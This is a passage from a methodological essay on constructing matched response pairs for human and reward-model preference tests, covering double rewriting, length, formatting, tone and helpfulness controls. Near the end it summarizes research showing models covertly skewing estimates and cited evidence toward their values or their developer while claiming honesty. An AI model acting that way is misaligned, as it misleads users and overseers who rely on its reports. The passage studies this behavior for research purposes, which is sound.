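A single rewrite also leaves a difference between the responses because a model has reworked only one of them. No instruction can remove this difference, but the designer can avoid it by pasting in the change. If reworking makes text smoother, raters may prefer the rewrite for that reason alone. *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a control in which a model also paraphrases the original, changing about as much of the text but not the attribute. If raters react just as strongly to the paraphrase, the attribute probably didn't cause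 their reaction to the rewrite.

A paraphrase can easily match the number of tokens changed by a small edit, but matching a large edit is hard. In one test case, a 58-token description of a symptom, changing the patient's gender took one token change, and so did the matching paraphrase. Making the description more colorful took 222 token changes, and the closest paraphrase after 50 retries had only 142.

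### Rewriting twice

The designer can instead use a double rewrite, so that the model has edited both responses in the pair. The model changes the target behavior in the original response, then changes it back in a second edit. The designer compares the two edited versions and does not use the original.

Reber and colleagues developed RATE to measure how much one attribute of a response, such as positive sentiment, changes a reward model's score when everything else stays the same. A reward model scores responses, as the preference model does in *Constitutional AI*.

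Let $R(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $W$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if not. Let $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ be ideal versions of the response that differ only in that attribute. The effect can then be averaged over the responses that already have the attribute (the "treated" ones, a term from medical trials), over those that lack it, or over all of them:

$$ATT = E[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0)) \mid W = 1]$$

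$$ATU = E[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0)) \mid W = 0]$$

$$ATE = P(W=1)\,ATT + P(W=0)\,ATU$$

If the attribute is arguing both sides, *ATT* is how much balanced responses would lose by becoming one-sided, and *ATU* is how much one-sided responses would gain by becoming balanced. The two can differ, since adding the critics' case to a short answer might help a lot, while cutting it from a long one might do little harm.

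Nobody can observe both ideal versions, so every estimate relies on stand-ins. The naive estimator takes the average score of the responses that have the attribute and subtracts the average score of those that don't:

$$\hat{\tau}_{naive} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i, y_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of responses with and without the attribute. This is the same as comparing ordinary pairs, so it includes the effects of everything that tends to occur with the attribute.

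The other two estimators use rewrites. Write $Re(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ with the attribute set to $w$. Leaving out the prompt for brevity, each response contributes one of these differences:

| Estimator | If the response started with the attribute | If it started without |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | $R(y) - R(Re(y,0))$ | $R(Re(y,1)) - R(y)$ |
| Double rewrite | $R(Re(Re(y,0),1)) - R(Re(y,0))$ | $R(Re(y,1)) - R(Re(Re(y,1),0))$ |

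The full procedure has five steps:

1. Label each response 1 or 0 for the attribute.
2. Have a model switch each response to the opposite label and change nothing else.
3. Have it switch each rewrite back.
4. Score both rewritten versions and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average the differences separately for responses that started as 1 and as 0, which gives *ATT* and *ATU*, and combine the two in proportion to their numbers to get *ATE*.

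The original's score is not used. Step 3 needs its own instruction. For the novelist, the instruction would be to replace the sentence about long first novels that succeeded with a warning that literary agents usually look for 80,000 to 100,000 words. The instruction includes the figures because the model might otherwise supply wrong ones.

Reber and colleagues tried the method on a case where they knew the right answer: whether a film review starts with a vowel should make no difference to its score. They added typos to the reviews that did start with a vowel and left the others alone. One review with typos began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see", as instructed, but also fixed the spelling. The second rewrite restored "It was great" and kept the correct spelling.

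| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Double rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, but it was the typos that lowered the review's score by two points, not starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither version it compares has typos.

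Another review started with "My" and had no typos. Its three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. With just these two reviews, the naive estimate of the vowel's effect is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. The single-rewrite estimate is the average of −2.0 and 0, or −1.0. The double-rewrite estimate is the average of 0 and −0.1, or −0.05.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right answer on average if two assumptions hold. They divide a response into the target attribute $W$, the features $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the features $\xi$ that it might change (such as spelling).

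The first assumption is that unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so $\xi$ has the same probability distribution after the rewrite whether the model adds or removes the attribute. GPT-4o meets this condition for typos if it corrects them equally often in both directions.

The second assumption is that effects on the score add up:

$$R(x, y) = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi)$$

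A spelling mistake must therefore cost the same number of points in a response with the attribute as in one without.

For a response that started with the attribute, the expected difference between the double rewrite and the rewrite is then

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + E\,R_{\xi}\big] - \big[R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + E\,R_{\xi}\big] = R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z)$$

The two $E\,R_{\xi}$ terms are equal by the first assumption, so they cancel and leave only the effect of the target attribute. The same argument applies to responses that started without the attribute. If the scores are also bounded and the examples are an independent random sample of both kinds, all three averages are unbiased. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

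Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are only sufficient. The theorem shows that the method can work, but not whether a particular rewriting model meets the conditions.

Two of their published examples show the method succeeding and failing. In both, GPT-4o was changing the sentiment of a chatbot's response. One response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. When GPT-4o rewrote it to be positive, the new version explained the service instead. The single-rewrite estimate for that response is 0.031, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.014 because both of the versions it compares explain the service.

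The other response listed potatoes, tomatoes and other vegetables as popular choices. GPT-4o made it negative by calling them unpopular, and then positive again by calling them exciting. The negative version is probably false, unlike the positive one. This error comes from making the response negative, so double rewriting doesn't remove it. A similar problem could arise if a model makes a balanced answer one-sided by replacing the critics' case with weaker material.

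The effect of a change may also depend on the rest of the response. If the rewriting model gives both responses to the novelist a more cheerful opening, it may suit encouragement but grate before bad news.

The first assumption also implies that the second rewrite must leave $\xi$ in the same state, on average, as the first. Some changes level off in this way. For example, a model can correct a typo only once, and *Voice Under Revision* found smaller shifts in writing that was already close to the models' preferred style. But other changes continue, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that the drift in certainty compounded when models paraphrased medical text repeatedly.

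Suppose the second rewrite adds certainty that raises the score by *d* points. The estimated effect of balance is then *d* too high if the original was balanced, because the double rewrite is the balanced member of the pair, and *d* too low if the original was one-sided. A designer can cancel this error in the overall average by starting half the pairs from complying responses and half from contrast responses, but *ATT* and *ATU* will each still be biased.

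Results from He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give another reason to create pairs both by adding a behavior and by removing it. In *RewardExplainer*, they trained a model to suggest which behavior made a reward model prefer one response to another. They tested each suggestion by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one of their better results, adding it raised the score 65% of the time, removing it lowered the score 59% of the time, and both happened 48% of the time. In more than a quarter of cases, then, the score moved as expected in only one direction. The rewrite in the other direction may have been faulty, or the behavior may have mattered more in one response than in the other. Either way, a designer who only removes a behavior could get a different answer from one who only adds it.

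### How well double rewriting works

In the full version of the vowel experiment, Reber and colleagues varied how many words had typos. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Their next test used a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They treated its output as the score and estimated the effect of length, which should be about zero. They then selected reviews so that length and sentiment were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The naive estimate changed sharply as the link strengthened. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved.

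A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on an ordinary reward model's score, so the true effect was unknown. It should have stayed constant as the researchers gradually linked helpfulness to complexity, but the naive estimate rose. Both rewriting estimates stayed roughly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

They also applied the method to several leading reward models. The naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than the double-rewrite estimates. The results suggest that much of reward models' apparent bias toward long answers, which researchers often criticize, comes from the naive comparison. If the longer answers in a dataset also tend to be better, a reward model that scores answers only on quality will appear to reward length.

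One of the models they tested came from a project meant to correct such biases in another model. According to the double-rewrite estimate, the correction reduced length bias less than it had seemed to, and it may have accidentally led the new model to penalize complexity.

The method works only when the attribute makes sense for the text. Reber and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to add sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it wrote phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". They dropped datasets where this happened often. GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question when it should have rewritten it, so they added an instruction against that. They judged the quality of the rewrites by reading them, since there is no correct version to compare them with.

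### Averages and individual pairs

Double rewriting corrects the average over many pairs, but any particular pair may still differ in more than the intended respect. In the vowel experiment, a typo that GPT-4o fixed in one rewrite but missed in the other would distort that pair, and only the average over all the reviews would be right. Reber and colleagues could use many pairs because reward models are cheap to run and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. A test with human raters may have only a few dozen pairs.

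Suppose raters like a behavior enough to give it a lead of 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which corresponds to 60% of votes. Suppose also that rewriting errors add 2 points to the complying response's lead in half the pairs and subtract 2 points in the other half. The errors cancel exactly in the scores, but they don't cancel in the votes:

| | Gap in scores | Share choosing the complying response |
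|---|---|---|
| No rewriting errors | 0.4 | 60% |
| Pairs where errors help it | 2.4 | 92% |
| Pairs where errors hurt it | −1.6 | 17% |
| Average of the two kinds of pair | 0.4 | 54% |

The vote share can't go above 100%, so errors that help add fewer votes than errors that hurt take away. If the designer converts the overall 54% back into a score, the lead comes out at about 0.17, less than half its true size. Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to models that compare two responses directly. However, the designer must still average on a scale where the effects add up, and they don't add up on the scale of vote shares.

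Looking at pairs one at a time is worse. In half of them, a large majority votes against a behavior that raters like, so a developer who trains a model on the winners of those pairs would be training it against that behavior. With only ten pairs and errors of this size, even the average gap in scores would typically be off by about 0.6, which is larger than the effect.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports human ratings of double-rewritten pairs, but the best method changes when the number of pairs is small. When the target behavior fits in one sentence, as it does for the novelist, replacing that sentence gives a cleaner pair than rewriting the whole response twice. Double rewriting is more useful for behaviors that run through a whole response, such as supportiveness, provided the designer can use many prompts and starts with some responses that show the behavior and some that don't.

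## Keeping length and formatting equal

Whichever method produces a pair, the two responses will often differ in length, because following a principle usually takes extra words. In the basic-income answer, the supporters' case takes 28 words and the critics' case another 19, so dropping the critics' case makes that part 40% shorter. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had a model write balanced answers to political questions, with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Caveats, reasons and politeness also add text. In one set of pairs in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, the more polite responses are 29% longer and contain 37% more hedging words.

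This matters because raters tend to prefer longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and creativity. The survey didn't mention length, formatting or refusal language, but these predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures of the attributes it did mention. The size of the preference for length varies by language. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, human raters favored longer responses most often in Hindi, where they did so in 85.6% of comparisons on relevance.

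AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had an AI judge compare a GPT-4 model's answers with the same model's standard ones. The model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

Some raters may therefore choose a balanced answer because it is longer. But they may also like long answers for what the extra words contain. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates the amount of information in a response, which grows with length, from qualities that don't depend on length, such as trustworthiness. An answer can also be longer because it repeats itself, and raters may react quite differently to repetition than to added information.

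### When the better answer is also the longer one

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to the same level. They didn't mention length, but the excellent responses were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones.

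Practicing lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons between responses of different levels. The response intended to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, and the lawyers chose it in 66.9%. Because the intended better response was almost always longer, the lawyers could have been recognizing good analysis or favoring long documents.

Larger gaps in length did not consistently produce larger majorities, although they should have if sheer length were deciding the votes. The lawyers chose the better response 64.0% of the time in the quarter of comparisons with the smallest gaps (3 to 337 words) and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest (962 to 3,171 words). Yang and colleagues note that this is consistent with raters responding more to which text is longer than to how much longer it is.

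They then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent response and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, aiming for a word count of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the length of the excellent response and $w_B$ is the original length of the weaker one. If the excellent response had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. They accepted the first complete version that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent response. Twelve of the lawyers returned to compare the new pairs, making 300 judgments that the researchers could match to their earlier ones.

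| Comparison | Judgments | Chose excellent when it was longer | Chose excellent when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Reversing the lengths turned a clear majority for the excellent responses into a minority. Yang and colleagues split the result into a part *L* that goes with length and a remainder *Q*:

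$$p_{before} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad p_{after} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7% gives *L* = 13.3 percentage points. Their average, 57.0%, is 7.0 points above 50%, so *Q* = 7.0 points. About two-thirds of the excellent responses' original advantage is therefore associated with length. The 95% confidence interval for *Q* runs from 0.7 to 13.2 points, so the remaining advantage could be close to zero.

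Yang and colleagues do not call the 13.3 points a bias toward length. A weaker response with three times as many words can cover legal issues that the original missed, so lawyers may have had good reason to prefer it. Writing to a word count may also have changed its quality in other ways. The split assumes that neither effect changed *Q*, and that being longer helps the excellent response exactly as much as being shorter hurts it.

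### When the extra words are padding

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes a test in which GPT-4o produced double-rewritten pairs for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For length, GPT-4o was told to make the response longer and "change *nothing* else", so the extra words were supposed to add little.

For each feature, the researchers collected human judgments on 100 triples, each made up of a prompt and its two rewritten responses. Three people judged each triple, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves because those prompts were technical questions about language research. They also had four reward models score the pairs.

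| Feature | How often people chose the response with more of it | How often reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

People rejected the longer response about two-thirds of the time. This doesn't contradict the lawyers' choices, since the longer legal responses probably contained more analysis. The 33.7% may not reflect length alone. In the study's example, a 10-word sentence about exercise grows to 41 words and "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification", so some raters may have objected to the jargon. GPT-4o produced each longer response by expanding an ordinary one, so the result may not apply to shortening an answer that was long to begin with.

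Three commercial models that the researchers used as judges chose the sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the models' training data. People had chosen the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The models may have learned these patterns as shortcuts and exaggerated them. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people.

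To correct this, the researchers took training pairs in which neither response showed a given feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, kept the original winner marked as better, and trained the reward models on the resulting pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement coming from vagueness and jargon. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models' preference for structure had already been about as strong as people's, so training against it overcorrected. A designer who treats every preference for a longer or better organized answer as an error can overcorrect in the same way.

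### Ways to match length

A designer can set a word budget for each prompt. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each message five times without any style instruction and averaged the word counts. They then added a request to answer "in around" that many words to every later prompt for that message. This keeps the budget realistic, since a greeting needs fewer words than a question about tax.

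Models often miss length targets. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to summarize news articles in a tenth of their length. The most accurate model's first drafts came within 10% of the target 60% of the time, and the least accurate model's only 7%. The researchers then used a program to count the words, report the error to the model and request another draft. After up to 100 attempts, all but 4 of the 800 summaries were within the limit. The average length difference between winning and losing summaries shrank from 13–14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins with AI judges fell from 74% to 57%.

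Under a tight word budget, a balanced answer must fit two cases into the space of one. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test in which models write planning briefs of up to 3,000 words, measures prioritization as well as knowledge because of its cap. Similarly, raters who reject a short balanced answer may be reacting to its two thin arguments rather than to its balance. Setting the budget at the complying response's natural length avoids this problem, but the contrast response must then fill extra space.

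If the designer pads the contrast response with greetings or repetition, raters may mark it down for the padding, which makes the principle look more popular than it is. More arguments from supporters are better filler. The omission contrast for basic income already does this, replacing the critics' 19 words with a 20-word sentence from supporters. But this filler also adds substance to the contrast response, so raters will choose the balanced response only if they prefer balance to a fuller case for one side.

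Trimming the longer response has the opposite risk of making the principle look less popular than it is. The balanced answer loses little without its greeting and closing offer, but cutting Finland and Alaska removes evidence that raters may value. A designer with time to test both versions can trim the complying response in one pair and pad the contrast response in another. If raters prefer the complying response in both pairs, the principle has fairly robust support.

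Another option is to make the complying response longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. The effect of length then cancels in the average score, provided that extra words help or hurt both kinds of response equally. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that estimating the effect of length requires some long and some short responses of each kind. Statistically adjusting for length after rating has the same requirement. But every pair still has an obvious difference in length, so this method needs many pairs. It also requires terse balanced answers and wordy one-sided ones, which may read unnaturally.

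An easier check is to look only at existing pairs in which the favored response isn't longer. *SAGA* (2026), a study of Nordic language models, ran this check with native speakers of Icelandic. Leaving out ties, they preferred the new model's text in 78% of all judgments and in 77% of those where it was no longer than the alternative. Only 19 of the 48 pairs met that condition, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

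Responses of similar length can still differ in style. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15%. The responses that an AI judge had rated higher still contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the lower-rated ones.

### Matching lists and headings

Formatting can affect votes even more than length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the more structured response roughly nine times out of ten. It is unclear exactly how the paired responses differed, because the appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. Even so, a preference that strong could easily hide the effect of a clause.

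A model that presents both sides may well put them in two lists, "For" and "Against". The simplest control is to require plain paragraphs in both responses, although this removes a layout that suits the balanced one. The designer could instead give the one-sided response two lists of the same length, perhaps "Effects on workers" and "Effects on the economy". Both responses then look natural, but the one-sided response may seem more thorough than such responses usually do. A short program can confirm that the two have the same number of headings, list items, paragraphs and bold phrases.

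### When length is part of the behavior

Some clauses are about length. A response can't become more concise while keeping the same number of words, so Cho and colleagues dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from the styles they tested. To test "be concise", the designer should vary the length and keep the content the same, for example by giving the same facts and advice in 40 words and in 120.

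Balance is less straightforward because a model that follows "present both sides" will usually write more, even though nobody votes for that principle to get longer responses. The designer therefore has to choose between measuring the principle's total effect and its effect at fixed length. The total effect is how much more or less people like a response when it follows the principle and its length changes naturally. The effect at fixed length is the same difference when both responses have the same number of words.

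Let $s(c, \ell)$ be the Bradley–Terry score of a response of length $\ell$, with $c = 1$ if it follows the clause and $c = 0$ if not. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the natural lengths of the two kinds of response, then

$$\text{total effect} = s(1, \ell_1) - s(0, \ell_0)$$

$$\text{effect at fixed length } \ell = s(1, \ell) - s(0, \ell)$$

Suppose a one-sided answer about basic income naturally takes 60 words and a balanced one 120. The designer also writes a longer one-sided answer and a shorter balanced one, and ratings give these invented scores:

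| Answer | 60 words | 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| One side | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both sides | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The total effect compares the two natural answers and equals 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so 69% of raters choose balance. At a fixed 120 words, the effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and only 57% choose balance. The one-sided answer gains the other 0.5 from being longer. At a fixed 60 words, which leaves little room for both cases, the effect is 0.1 and 52% choose balance. Because the effect depends on the fixed length, a designer should report that length with the result.

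The two measurements can give opposite results. Stray and colleagues note that extra viewpoints can make a response less desirable by making it harder to read. Suppose raters like hearing both sides but dislike the extra length, so that a 120-word one-sided answer scores −0.5 and a 120-word balanced answer scores −0.2. The balanced answer then wins 57% of votes against the one-sided answer of the same length, but only 45% against the natural 60-word answer.

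Raters also differ in how they feel about length. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings. Two groups could therefore value balance equally and still vote differently on the natural pair.

A developer deciding whether to train a model on the principle needs to know the total effect, including the effect of length, because users will get the longer answers. Someone who wants to know whether people value hearing both sides needs the effect at fixed length. Three responses are enough to measure both effects: the balanced answer, the one-sided answer at its natural length, and a one-sided answer extended to match the balanced one. If people prefer the short answer to the balanced one, but the balanced one to the extended one, the developer could try writing shorter balanced answers before abandoning the principle.

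## Keeping tone, helpfulness and overall quality equal

Two responses written to the same word budget can still differ in tone, helpfulness and writing quality. Raters care about all three, and an instruction to change one behavior often changes these too.

### Tone

Cho and colleagues used their word budgets to test how a one-word style instruction affects other features of a response. They surveyed 125 papers on conversational agents and chose 13 style words that researchers often use in instructions, including friendly, professional, impartial, expert and empathetic. Eight models answered everyday messages and practical requests, once with an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response" and once without. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then compared the two answers on each of the 13 features, judging, for example, whether the friendly answer or the neutral one was more professional.

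If an instruction left a feature unchanged, the styled answer would win about 50% of the comparisons on it. For features the instruction didn't mention, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points, and by at least 10 points in 59% of the combinations of instruction and feature. Some of these shifts are unsurprising, since a friendly answer will usually seem polite too. But similarity in meaning between the instructed style and the feature explained only about 13% of the variation, so a designer can't predict most of the shifts from the words' meanings.

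One of the clearest conflicts was between friendliness and professionalism. In everyday conversation, Llama 3.1 8B's friendly answers won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism. The figure was about 16% for Gemma 4 31B and 15% for Qwen3.5 9B. The researchers looked closely at one model's answers and found that the friendly ones added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance, good wishes and offers of help, which made them both friendlier and less professional. Expert answers added mechanisms, alternatives and edge cases, which showed expertise but could make the part the user needed harder to find.

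The effects also depend on which trait is requested. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful.

Cho and colleagues tried four remedies on the top-ranked side effect for each model and type of conversation. The simplest was an instruction that names both styles, such as "Please be friendly but professional." Steering adjusts the model's internal activity toward or away from the second style while it writes. The other two remedies train the model on answers it wrote under the two-style instruction. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate those answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor them over answers with the side effect.

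| Remedy | Change in the requested style's win rate | Change in the other style's win rate, in the desired direction | Cases where the requested style fell below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming both styles | −13.5 points | +28.5 points | 12.5% |
| Steering | −21.9 points | +19.2 points | 41.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −22.1 points | +26.6 points | 16.7% |
| DPO | −26.9 points | +29.8 points | 58.3% |

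On average, every remedy improved the second style and weakened the first, but there were exceptions. When one model had to be both expert and efficient, its win rate for expertise held steady under two of the remedies and rose from 60% to 71% under DPO.

The 13 features don't include "balanced" or "cautious". The nearest is "impartial", and for two models answering practical requests, its top-ranked side effect was a more professional answer. If a designer makes a pair by adding "be balanced" to one of the prompts, raters may end up comparing a formal answer with a chatty one. "Be cautious" would probably add disclaimers, softer verbs and advice to see an expert, which some raters will find considerate and others cold. Adding "but stay friendly" may restore the warmth but remove some of the caution, which would weaken the contrast being tested.

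Balance is more plausibly separable than friendliness, because friendliness is largely a matter of wording, while balance depends on which arguments appear. The designer can therefore change the balance by swapping arguments, as in the basic-income pair, without giving the model any style instructions.

If the behavior runs through the whole text, the designer can generate many versions and keep the best. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts by changing three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They treated each text as a point in a four-dimensional space and measured how much of its movement was off course:

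$$\text{off-course share} = \frac{\text{distance moved at right angles to the request}}{\text{total distance moved}}$$

A perfect rewrite scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models in the test, had a median score of 0.718. By Pythagoras, the movement along the requested direction was about 0.70 of the total distance, so the unwanted change was slightly larger than the wanted one. Some of the unwanted change came from changing the three requested attributes in the wrong proportions. Telling models not to change anything else didn't solve the problem. Generating many versions and keeping the one closest to the request helped but took a lot of computing.

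To choose among versions by tone, the designer has to measure it, and a language model can do this if the question is narrow. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. An AI judge still rated the answer as more personalized than an ordinary one, at 1.78 against 0.81. To avoid such errors, they ask judges about one feature at a time, on a scale where both ends are acceptable. "Which is more formal?" is a safer question than "Which has the better tone?" because the judge may answer the second by picking the better response overall.

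### Helpfulness

Many principles concern when an assistant should refuse, hedge or refer the user to an expert. A response that follows such a principle often gives the user less of what they asked for.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much people mind being refused. They wrote questions that could be innocent or harmful depending on the motive, such as a request for classic jokes. They then showed 480 people in the US these questions, with a benign or malicious motive and a response, and collected 3,840 ratings. The responses were bare refusals, refusals with reasons, offers of safer information, vague partial answers and full answers. Full answers rated best. On measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction, partial answers fell less than half as far below full answers as bare refusals did. The motive made almost no difference to the ratings overall.

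If a designer tests a principle about caution by comparing a bare refusal with a full answer, the full answer will probably win because it is more helpful, whatever raters think of caution. The study can't show how much of the penalty came from the missing help, because the responses also differed in other ways. For example, the sample bare refusal, "I can't answer that", is four words long. The partial answers didn't mention that anything was missing, so some participants may not have noticed.

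Hedging also makes a response less helpful when the user wants a decision. Models hedge even when they aren't instructed to. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), 63.4% of model-written debate essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1% of essays by people. A contrast response that should commit to an answer may therefore still hedge, which shrinks the difference being tested.

To keep helpfulness equal, the designer can list the facts and next steps that a user needs and put them in both responses. Suppose the clause is "be cautious when you can't be certain", and a user writes:

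> My car's brakes have started squeaking. Can I still drive it to work tomorrow?

A model asked for a cautious answer might write only "I can't assess your brakes, so please ask a mechanic." A better complying response would be:

> You can probably drive it, but I can't be sure without seeing the brakes. Squeaking often comes from damp or worn pads. If you hear grinding or the pedal feels soft, I wouldn't drive it. Otherwise, I'd book a brake check this week.

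The contrast response changes only the first sentence:

> Yes, you can drive it to work tomorrow. Squeaking often comes from damp or worn pads. If you hear grinding or the pedal feels soft, you shouldn't drive it. Otherwise, it's worth booking a brake check this week.

Both responses give the same causes, warning signs and next step, and their first sentences are the same length. The main difference is how certain they sound.

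Refusals are harder to match because withholding help is part of the behavior. But many clauses concern how an assistant should refuse, and to test those, both responses can refuse the same thing. In one prompt from the dataset by Hitzig and colleagues, a manager thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants favored both a criterion that calls for a clear moral objection and one that calls for a neutral tone without scolding. To test the moral objection criterion, both responses could decline, warn that such discrimination is illegal, and suggest asking every candidate the same job-related questions. The complying response would then add "It is also unfair to judge anyone by their sex," and the contrast response would instead add "That applies to promotions as well as to new hires."

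As with length, the designer can test a natural pair alongside the matched one, since a model's cautious answers may usually contain fewer facts.

### Quality of writing and argument

The contrast response is often the worse of the two. Designers usually start with a complying response that a model wrote freely, then ask for a version without the behavior, so only the contrast response is written under a constraint.

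Developers also train models to follow many of the principles that a designer might want to test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits the company has used in training, including "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views." If a designer asks such a model for a one-sided political answer, it may write a weak one or include arguments for the other side.

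A model might also argue less well for positions it disfavors, but the evidence is mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent. The models then debated each other in front of an AI judge, arguing both sides. All four were more persuasive when they defended their own views. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against its own view, without knowing which were which, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant.

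These results may be compatible. The judge in the debates was also a language model, and it picked the same position about 85% of the time, regardless of which model defended it. If the judge shared most of the debaters' views, those views would have won more often even if the debaters argued both sides equally well. The study had no human judges, so it doesn't show which arguments people would find better.

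*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's values can bias its answers without the model disclosing it. The tests covered numerical estimates, forecasts, summaries of research, grading, supposedly random choices and, in an exploratory experiment, effort on a task, but not how well models argue for positions they disfavor. In one test, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentions that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate is above a certain number. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that would trigger the donation. Claude models often did this while claiming in their reasoning to be giving an honest, accurate figure.

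In the test most relevant to response pairs, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one asks for research on how much interesting work matters. A paper on how employees can reshape their jobs appeared in 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers when the offer came from Anthropic, the model's developer, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper in terms more favorable to leaving the current job when the offer came from Anthropic. A model that writes the cases for and against basic income could choose evidence unevenly in the same way, and the designer might not notice because both cases would read well.

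Designers can check whether a model treats opposing sides equally well before using it. Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, then has another model judge whether the answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In a test with 1,350 such pairs, scores ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the basic-income pair, the designer could ask the model for the best case on each side and compare the answers. An AI grader can miss problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes GPT-5 passing some pairs in which one response seemed helpful but failed to engage with the request.

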